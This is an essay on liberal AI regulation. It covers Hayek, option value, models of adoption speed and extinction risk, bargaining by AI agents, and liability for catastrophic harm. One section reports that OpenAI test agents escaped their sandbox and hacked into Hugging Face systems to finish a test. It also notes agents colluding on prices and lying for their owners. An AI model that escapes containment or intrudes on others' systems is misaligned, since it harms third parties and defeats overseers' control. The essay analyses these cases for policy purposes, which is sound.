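Goldstein and Salib defend Hayek's argument against the objection that a sufficiently capable AI could do what Soviet planners could not. They distinguish aggregating information from eliciting it. A powerful computer can process vast amounts of data, but someone has to get the data from people first. Markets do this by making people choose and pay. If Hayek was right in 1968, a planner without markets would lack some of the information because nobody would have made the choices that create it.

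Their reply works better for consumers than for producers. An AI assistant that has observed what a person buys, eats and complains about for ten years might predict their choices well, but the person would still have reason to exaggerate their needs if a planner were giving out goods for free. In production, much of the tacit knowledge Hayek described belonged to workers. If AI systems run the factories, that knowledge will be in software, which an owner can copy or inspect in ways that are impossible with a foreman's experience. A single company could then coordinate far more activity centrally than any company does today.

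Rival companies would still hide their plans from one another and from the state, so a government planner would lack some of the knowledge it needed. None of this is an argument against ordinary safety rules, which do not require anyone to plan an economy.

Goldstein and Salib also defend democracy as a way of correcting errors, which requires even less foresight. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, without having to recognise the best policy in advance, and the next government can reverse what the last one did. Markets correct errors in a similar way when customers abandon a bad product. Both methods work only if people survive the error and can still undo it.

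### When waiting pays

Suppose a government can let a company release a powerful AI system today or make it wait a year. The system would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year. It also has a 1 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw that would do $2 trillion of permanent damage, so the expected damage is $20 billion.

If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is a mistake, because the country gives up $10 billion and then faces the same risk. If a year of testing is certain to reveal the flaw, waiting is better, because it costs $10 billion and avoids $20 billion of expected damage. The two options are equally good if the tests have a 50 per cent chance of catching the flaw. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

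The answer changes if people can reverse the damage or stop it early. Suppose the company could switch the system off after the first $100 billion of harm. The expected damage would then fall to $1 billion, and even a perfect test would not justify a year's wait. Most software resembles this case, and Thierer's default gives the right result for it.

Sometimes people can discover a flaw only by using the system. The government could then allow a trial in a region with a twentieth of the population. It would give up $9.5 billion of the year's benefits and avoid $19 billion of the expected damage, if the flaw showed up within the year and the harm stayed in the region. Harm from bad medical advice would probably stay there, but the damage from catastrophic misuse might spread. Winter and Bullock call for radical efforts to keep options open partly because governments may face such choices with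 little warning.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on the speed of adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology is the kind that leads to a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes this less likely. If a disaster happens, the damage is proportional to the technology's power, and some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

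A sector should adopt the new technology once

*extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is trapped*

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster occurs if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes the lasting damage and the output the old technology would have produced. In the special case where every sector can always switch back, η is zero and permissionless innovation is the right policy, because each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it is better than the old one.

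In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster occurs after 20 years on average, half the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of danger from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

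When the possible damage is severe, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its power to do damage also grows faster. And when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

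These timetables should not guide policy. The 20 per cent figure is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, with the doubling meant to cover lesser disasters. In the model, the two technologies also start at equal quality, so waiting gives up almost no benefit in the early years. Delay would give up more if the AI system already outperformed the technology it replaced.

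A third assumption of the model is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans challenges this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He argues that if people learn about harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, includes misinformation and disruption to education among his examples of harms that are hard to assess before real deployment.

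Gans is probably right about education, since no laboratory test can show what ten years of AI homework help does to a generation. But developers can test before release whether a model will help someone attack a power plant, so the best speed depends on the harm. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans expects some consequences of AI to be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. This is close to one of Acemoglu and Lensman's proposals, a "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time and lets the others choose freely.

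### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. They should stop using the AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

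With a risk of 1 per cent a year that ratio is ten, so it is worth starting. How long to continue depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Jones finds that people should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is only five and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so his results are useful for showing how much the answer depends on them.

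Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start and allows AI to lengthen lives. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in his calculations.

| Benefit of AI | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

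If wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe. Cures that lengthen lives are a much better reason than economic growth to develop AI quickly. They justify a much larger risk because cures and catastrophes both change a person's chance of dying.

But Jones compares using AI with never using it, and most proposals for regulation would only delay it. He does not calculate the effect of a one-year delay, but his assumptions allow a rough estimate. If γ is 2 and AI brings 10 per cent growth and halves the death rate, waiting a year does about as much harm as two-thirds of a percentage point of extinction risk. The wait is therefore worth it if a year of safety work would lower the risk from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, even counting everyone who dies in the meantime, but not if the work would achieve nothing.

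Jones acknowledges that safety research might make a delay worthwhile. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his table allows.

### Rules for an ignorant regulator

Hayek's objection applies here because somebody has to judge how dangerous a system is, and the developer usually knows more than the state. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes on risk fall short because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

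Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works even if the regulator knows nothing about what the company knows. They distinguish learning by doing, which may expose society to irreversible harm, from learning by waiting, which postpones the benefits. They propose that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose, on its own information, if it ran the technology itself. No other rule gives society a better result in the worst case.

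The proof relies on the company being more willing to take risks than society is. If such a company still goes slower than the cap allows, it must see a good reason to keep its options open, and society also benefits from that caution. The regulator can therefore let the company choose any speed below the cap without knowing its reasons.

This is a good answer to the claim that regulators need to know everything firms know. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator wants what is best for society, can measure how far a technology has scaled, and can enforce the cap. A regulator with poor information would set a poor cap. The rule also goes beyond minimal regulation, because it lets officials stop a developer from expanding. A liberal who accepts it therefore has reason to confine it to irreversible harms.

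## Externalities and bargaining by AI agents

Most of the harm that businesses do to outsiders is neither catastrophic nor permanent. A delivery depot wakes a street at five in the morning, or a data centre's backup generators fill the air with diesel fumes. Governments usually respond to such externalities with a tax, a permit or a ban. A liberal who distrusts regulators can ask why the people concerned don't make a deal instead. The usual answer is that a deal among many people takes too much time and effort. AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, could reduce both.

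### Coase's cattle

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that restraining a factory to prevent harm to its neighbours harms its owner and customers. He therefore rejected the usual view that the law has to restrain the factory, and asked instead which harm is worse.

His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's field, where the third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he will keep that steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and the rancher gives up that money if he keeps the steer. Keeping the steer costs him $3 either way, so the law changes who pays whom but not how many cattle he keeps.

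Economists turned this into the Coase theorem, which holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient result whoever holds the right at the start. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, points out that Coase never meant to offer a theorem and treated costless bargaining as a convenient fiction. In practice bargaining has transaction costs, and when they exceed the gain from a deal, people don't make it. The law's choice of who holds the right then affects what gets produced. Coase thought economists overrated regulation, but he thought it was particularly likely to help with problems like smoke, which affect so many people that private deals cost too much.

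Suppose a firm earns 50 from a process that legally pollutes a street. Each of the street's 20 households loses 4, or 80 in total, so ending the pollution would produce a net gain of 30. The households could pay the firm 2.5 each to stop. But if each household must also spend 2 on finding the others, negotiating and signing an agreement, these costs total 40, which exceeds the gain of 30. If AI agents handle the bargaining and cut the cost to 1 per household, each spends 3.5 to avoid a loss of 4, and the deal can go ahead. A regulator could get the same result by banning the process, but would have to know or guess that the households' losses exceed the firm's earnings.

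### Krier's personal agents

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could make such deals routine and so replace much regulation. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Citing the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, he accepts that externalities are everywhere, but he thinks societies turned to central planners mainly because bargaining was too expensive.

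In his proposal, everyone has a personal agent that learns their preferences and negotiates with millions of others. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent broadcasts a high price for diesel lorries. A lorry's agent then either pays you and your neighbours a "clean air fee" or takes another route, while a neighbour in labour passes free of charge. Instead of a sugar tax, a health insurer's agent offers you a discount if you let your own agent discourage sugary purchases. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents can immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

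Krier recognises that one resident could block a deal for everyone else by demanding an absurd sum, so he proposes a voluntary bargaining club. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. Homeowners who keep making exaggerated claims would lose voting weight or pay a levy. The levy, modelled on a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger, would tax anyone who says their home is worth $10 million on that amount. A group that blocks a project would also have to compensate the wider public for lost benefits, such as cheaper rents.

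The state would remain as "framework guarantor", defining property rights, enforcing contracts, punishing crime and preventing catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, which Krier says nobody can price. He would also have some community questions settled by equal votes instead of money. This is close to minimal regulation, since the state would act through general law and leave most other matters to private bargaining.

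### Markets full of agents

Economists who study online markets also expect transaction costs to fall sharply, but they are less sure who will gain. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in their 2025 book chapter, *The Coasean Singularity*, that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. An agent could start bargaining over a summer rental eighteen months ahead and approach many owners at once. It could also ask an employer about maternity leave without revealing that the job applicant cares about it, if all applicants' agents had committed in advance to asking every permitted question.

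Cheap communication also causes congestion. Suppose an application costs a jobseeker's agent a cent to send and costs the employer a dollar to read. The jobseeker has no reason to hold back, so employers get more applications than they can sensibly judge, which is a new externality created by the agents. A reader who commented on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute argues that some transaction costs are useful because a person's willingness to bear them conveys information, as when an applicant spends an evening on one cover letter. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring some costs back, for example by charging people to post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages.

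Sellers will adapt as well. Shops still charge very different prices, although many economists predicted that the internet would eliminate these differences by making prices easy to compare. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. They also warn that one person could run many agents under false identities. In a negotiation over pollution, a street of 20 households might appear to have 500, all asking for compensation, so somebody would have to certify which households are real.

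Experiments on AI agents in markets have had mixed results, and most concern shopping and hiring rather than pollution. In a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers. Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a mock online store. A product's position on the page affected what the models bought, and sellers could win customers with small changes to a product's description. The shopping results count against the hope, shared by Shahidi and colleagues, that agents will be harder to manipulate than people.

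Agents that set prices could learn to keep them high. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price and 6 at a competitive one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 14 in the first week, but if the rival then matches the cut, both earn 6 a week from then on. After three weeks, the seller that cut its price has earned 26, when it would have earned 30 by keeping the price high. Two programs can learn this without exchanging messages. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing algorithms much simpler than today's AI agents learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that cut its price. Competition law has trouble with such cases because it usually looks for an agreement between the sellers, and here there is none. The ability to coordinate that would help residents bargain with a factory could also help sellers overcharge those residents.

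### What households keep to themselves

Even if agents cut the cost of contact to zero, the households on the street might still fail to make a deal. Suppose their losses differ, and each knows only its own. Ten of them lose 7 each and the other ten lose 1 each, so the total is still 80. They can't split the firm's price of 50 equally, because ten households would have to pay 2.5 each to avoid a loss of 1. So the agents ask each household how much it loses and divide the bill in proportion to the answers.

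A household that truthfully reports a loss of 7 pays about 4.4. If it reports 1 instead, it pays about 0.7 and still gets clean air, as long as enough of the others are honest. The deal still goes through if five households lie this way. If a sixth does too, the reported losses total only 44, less than the firm's price, and the pollution continues.

Krier wants each agent to be a tireless advocate for its owner. One difficulty is that a loyal agent would lie when lying helps its owner. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information when that gets the consumer a better price.

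Private information can prevent good deals even between two people. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study one buyer and one seller who each know only what the object is worth to them. The possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They prove that no bargaining procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

- each trader does best by being honest, provided the other is honest too;
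- neither expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider puts in money;
- they trade whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

A seller gains by pretending to need a higher price, and a buyer gains by pretending to have less use for the object. To get honest answers, the bargaining procedure has to reward both of them for telling the truth, and on average the rewards cost more than the trades bring in.

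If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, even the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher. In one procedure that achieves this, both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at $40 does best to ask for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 does best to offer about $48, so they miss a deal worth $20. The traders miss about 44 per cent of worthwhile deals but only about 16 per cent of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are the smaller ones. Smarter agents would not improve on this, since the proof covers every procedure.

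Some of the theorem's assumptions may fail. For example, it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however rich or poor the trade leaves them. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop that assumption and find that fully efficient trade is possible if people's preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information.

Large groups find it much harder to reach agreement. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person's gain or loss is private and unrelated to anyone else's. They prove that as the group grows, the chance that it approves a worthwhile change falls to zero. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that someone who understates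 their gain saves the same amount in a large group as in a small one, but the risk that the lie will ruin the deal shrinks as the group grows, so eventually everyone does better by lying. Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents is therefore in a worse position than the street of 20, even if agents can contact 10,000 people as easily as 20.

The best reply on Krier's behalf is that AI could make the information less private. Air sensors and medical records could show how much a household suffers from fumes, and since neighbours breathe much the same air, one household's claim could help check another's. This could work quite well for physical damage, but less well for a spoiled view or a noisy bar, where the loss depends on how much someone minds. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. These could prove that a child has been diagnosed with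 asthma, but not how much the parents would really pay for cleaner air.

### The bargaining club and the levy

Krier says members of his bargaining club do best by being honest, because an exaggerated claim may prevent a deal and doesn't increase the payment to the person who makes it. But a worthwhile deal can fail even when everyone is honest. Suppose a developer would earn 50 from a new building. Nineteen of the 20 households on the street would accept it for 2 each, and the last would want 4. Their minimum demands add up to 42, so a deal would be worth 8. But the club pays everyone the same price, and if all of them must agree, that price has to be 4. The developer would then have to pay 80, which is more than the building would earn, so there is no deal.

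The household that wants 4 also sets the price for everyone, so it gains by exaggerating if it thinks the developer can afford more. The same is true of any household that expects to be the most demanding on its street. A common price encourages honesty better when the developer needs only some of the plots, because most sellers then have little influence on the price. But a tall building spoils the view for the whole street, including people who refuse to sell.

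The club could give up unanimity and let a majority accept 2.2 each. The developer would pay 44 and put up the building, but the last household would get 2.2 for something it values at 4. A liberal could accept this if the household had joined the club earlier and knew the rules, much as people who buy a flat accept the decisions of the residents' association. A household that already knows it has more to lose than its neighbours has good reason not to join. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe earlier procedures that produce honest reports and efficient decisions without a subsidy, but some participants expect to lose from them, so somebody has to make them take part.

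The levy has a different weakness, which is that it encourages honest claims only if its rate matches the yearly chance of a sale. Somebody has to estimate that chance for each kind of right. A household that raises its claim by a dollar pays the levy on that dollar every year but collects the dollar only if someone accepts the price. If the chance of this is 10 per cent a year, a household gains by slightly inflating its claim under a 5 per cent levy and by understating it under a 20 per cent levy. The levy is also hard on people with strong attachments and little money. A pensioner who wouldn't give up her garden for a million dollars would have to pay tax on a million dollars to keep it. And since people with inflated claims won't volunteer to pay, the club would need the power to tax.

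### Who starts with the right

In the original example, the firm had the right to pollute. If the households have the right to clean air instead, the firm would have to pay them at least 80 for permission to pollute, which earns it only 50, so it stops without any negotiation. A legislature can make bargaining unnecessary by giving the right to the side that values it more, but it has to know which side that is. If each household lost only 1, the pollution would be worth allowing, but the firm would have to buy consent from each of the 20 households, all of which gain by exaggerating their losses.

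Residents understate their losses from pollution when they have to buy clean air and overstate them when they can sell it, so Neeman proposes dividing the right to clean air between them and the firm. The firm may pollute up to a legal limit, the residents can insist that it go no further, and a mediator helps them agree on a different level if that would suit everyone better. The temptations to understate and overstate losses then offset each other. Neeman shows that voluntary bargaining can sometimes be fully efficient if the limit is suitable. In those cases a range of limits will work, so legislators don't need to find an exact figure. In other cases an arbitrator has to impose the result, but only a little coercion is necessary.

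An AI mediator might make Neeman's scheme practical on a large scale. The scheme needs an official limit on pollution and perhaps a compulsory arbitrator, so the state would do more than Krier wants. But the limit would apply to a bakery as much as to a data centre, and a country could adopt it without passing any law specific to AI.

Who starts with a right also affects who ends up rich. Krier admits this and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash. In the street example, suppose that AI has taken the residents' jobs and each household can spare only 2. Together they can raise 40, which is less than the 50 the firm earns by polluting, so it keeps polluting even though it does 80 worth of damage. If the law had given the residents the right to clean air, they would not have needed any money to stop the firm. So who starts with a right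 matters more when AI makes most people poorer compared with the firms around them.

Krier would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic governments change them. This is reasonable for noise and smoke, which courts know well. But courts have had little time to decide whether people have a right to be free of drones over their gardens or thousands of sales calls from AI agents. In the meantime, firms can keep flying the drones and making the calls, so in practice they have the right to do so.

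### Agents of unequal quality

A rich firm may also have a better agent than the people it bargains with. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. In the meantime, he suggests public vouchers for agents, modelled on public defenders and school vouchers, or a basic allowance of computing power for everyone.

The comparison with phones holds only if extra computing power doesn't make an agent much better at bargaining. Shahidi and colleagues say that if extra computing power does give a large advantage, prices could rise with the amount at stake, although they expect the advantage to diminish eventually. Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI models negotiate with each other over consumer goods and found that some models got much better deals for their users than others. Some also made costly mistakes, such as overspending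 or accepting unreasonable terms. A commenter at the Cosmos Institute worries that AI agents could differ in intelligence far more than people do, and that someone with a stronger agent could cheat the payment system.

This inequality can cause gains to be lost as well as divided unfairly. In a bargaining model by Loertscher and Marx (2024), two parties with overlapping private values can reach an efficient result only if they have equal bargaining power, but they do not need equal ownership. A party that can dictate terms will sometimes demand more than the other is willing to pay, even when a deal could have benefited both. A voucher that buys everyone a basic agent would not fix this if the firm can spend a thousand times as much on its own.

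An agent may not work for its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and well connected to its services, but it may steer people towards whatever earns the platform money. Platforms could also block outside agents. Krier relies on competition to drive out disloyal agents, which works if users can tell that they got a bad deal. But someone who accepts 2.2 for a lost view may never learn that the developer would have paid 2.5.

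### Rulers who can't bind themselves

All these deals depend on a court to enforce them, so a deal with the government itself is a special case. Krier discusses this problem using Daron Acemoglu's term, the "political Coase theorem". If the Coase theorem applied to politics, rulers and citizens would always agree on efficient policies, whoever held power, because the losers could be paid to accept them. Suppose a ruler earns 50 from a monopoly that costs the citizens 80. They could pay him 60 to abolish it, and everyone would be better off. But once he has the money, he can bring the monopoly back. No higher authority can make him keep his promise, so citizens who expect him to break it won't pay.

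The citizens have the same problem, because they could promise the ruler a pension for giving up power and then cancel it once he has none. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports supporting evidence from a laboratory experiment. Participants reached better results for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some could do so, and even when using those commitments redistributed political power.

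Krier replies that public records of what everything costs would make theft by the state more obvious, and that automated audits could catch corruption. Both would help in a country where voters can remove a government or judges can overrule it. An automated escrow could also hold the citizens' 60 until the monopoly had been gone for a year. But a ruler who controls the police can ignore a public audit and order whoever runs the escrow to release the money. Citizens could not safely rely on their agents' deals with the government until courts and elections were strong enough to restrain it.

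## Catastrophic harm, liability and insurance

Residents can bargain with a factory over smoke because its owner obeys the courts and can afford to pay. Bargaining fails when someone uses AI to shut down a country's hospitals or spread a disease, because the attacker has no interest in a deal and the company that built the AI could pay for only a fraction of the damage. Some writers who oppose nearly all AI regulation make an exception for harm on this scale.

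### Why Ball and Krier make an exception

Dean Ball gives four reasons in his Hyperdimensional essay for wanting the state to manage catastrophic risks. One is that large-scale death and destruction are very bad. Another is that national defence is a main reason for having a state at all, so even a minimal state has a role here. His economic reason is that a catastrophe can cost far more than the responsible company is worth, which leaves the company little incentive to prevent it. Finally, he fears control by security agencies, so he wants to set narrow limits on the state's role beforehand.

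Ball's exception covers only misuse, not AI systems that cause harm on their own, and he is sceptical that AI could wipe out humanity. But his economic reason for the exception also applies to accidents, since a bankrupt company cannot compensate the victims of either.

Seb Krier makes a similar exception to his plan for bargaining agents. He writes that a terrorist with a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with". If a discovery would let one person threaten civilisation, Krier calls it a "recipe for ruin" and thinks the state should prohibit its use outright.

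One of Krier's examples, "easy nukes", is also a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Most people would never make one, but the few who did could destroy city after city. His hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation, unless states become much better at stopping crimes in advance and at cooperating with each other.

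The threat of a lawsuit does not deter an attacker who expects to die. One protection Bostrom considers is constant surveillance of everyone, which most liberals would find appalling. If advanced AI turned out to let individuals cause mass destruction, rules for the few companies able to build it would intrude on far fewer people than watching everyone who owns a computer. A liberal who takes this possibility seriously therefore has a reason to support such rules while only a few companies can build advanced AI.

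### How much of the damage a company bears

Ball imagines a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. He values Anthropic at $800 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it may cause, and Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, H the harm, and A the company's assets. If the company has to pay for the harm until its money runs out, it will choose x to minimise

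*x + p(x) × min(H, A)*

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Society would want it to minimise *x + p(x) × H* instead. The company stops spending when another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar of expected liability. If A is smaller than H, it reaches that point too early.

On Ball's figures, the company bears 16 per cent of the loss. A safety measure that cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $5 billion to society but only $0.8 billion to the company, so the company will turn it down if it costs $2 billion.

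The effect on the remaining risk can be large. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 1 per cent and each billion dollars spent on precautions halves it. Spending about $5.1 billion would be best for society and would lower the chance to 0.03 per cent. The company does best for itself by spending about $2.5 billion, which leaves a chance of 0.18 per cent, roughly six times as high. By spending $2.6 billion less on precautions, the company adds $7.6 billion to the expected damage.

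Ball's claim that a company in this position has little incentive to avoid catastrophe is a bit too strong, because its owners should fear losing the whole company. But the 16 per cent figure holds only if the company is certain to lose everything. If the victims have only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, and nothing else would ruin the company, its share falls to 4 per cent. It falls further if managers expect the government to rescue them, a problem that Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls "charity hazard".

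The victims would also probably collect much less than $800 billion. Most of an AI company's market value reflects the future profits investors expect, and few investors would still expect those profits after such a disaster.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. OpenAI could easily pay for the damage, so the case shows how well liability works when the defendant is not judgment-proof.

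OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of two models' hacking skills, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material to help them complete the test, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had not intended any of this. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that covered only released products would not have applied to it.

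OpenAI had some warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its research network. The staff on duty traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents got out through a different flaw. With hindsight, OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. A victim could call this negligence, while OpenAI could answer that nobody had known about the second flaw.

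OpenAI holds most of the evidence. It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alert of 27 June.

Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers. The Russian technology site iXBT relays the interview in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

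Others have sued instead. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems. The group seeks no money. It argues that OpenAI injured it by forcing it to divert resources to informing officials and the public (TuttoTech, *OpenAI finisce in tribunale per l'attacco dei propri agenti a Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). A 2025 California law prevents OpenAI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

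California's attorney general followed on 16 November with a suit for public nuisance and unfair competition. He wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and each of two named defendants to pay $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, but the court could count them differently. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). When the state filed suit, four months after the break-in, no court had ruled on whether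 OpenAI broke the law.

Supporters of minimal regulation can point out that both plaintiffs rely mainly on general laws against hacking, nuisance and unfair business practices. But the company that suffered the break-in decided that suing wasn't worth it, and a developer that expects victims to make that choice has less reason to be careful. The state's suit could also lead to detailed regulation through the courts, with a judge supervising an AI laboratory. California wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

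### Strict liability and damages for near misses

The ordinary rule is negligence, which requires a victim to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to dangerous activities such as blasting, and under it the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If Hugging Face had sued under strict liability, it would not have had to show that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June.

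Strict liability should appeal to people who share Hayek's doubts about regulators, because nobody outside the company has to decide which precautions are sensible. It also partly answers Ball's objection to judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms.

But strict liability doesn't give the company any more money to pay damages, and the victim still has to prove who caused the harm. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents did because it ran them on its own computers. If a criminal downloads a model, runs it at home and attacks a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model he used. Even if it does, the developer can argue that the criminal would have succeeded with a different model.

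In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil addresses the problem that a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe it causes. He proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The company would then have to pay for the risk while it still had the money to do so.

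Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage, and the court finds that the same failure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing Ball's $5 trillion disaster. The company could have paid at most $800 billion of that, which leaves $4.2 trillion unpaid. The court therefore adds a thousandth of the unpaid amount, $4.2 billion, to the $10 million. If courts do the same after every near miss, the company faces almost exactly the full expected harm and so has the incentive society would want.

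The one-in-a-thousand chance is hard to estimate. If the true figure is one in ten thousand, the company should pay $420 million instead, and a jury has no reliable way to tell which figure is right. The US Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would limit the extra payment in this example to about $90 million.

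Weil's proposal also depends on someone suing over the near miss. Hugging Face chose not to, and a developer that could owe billions for a minor accident would have a strong reason to keep it quiet. And some disasters may happen without a near miss first.

### When insurers reduce risk

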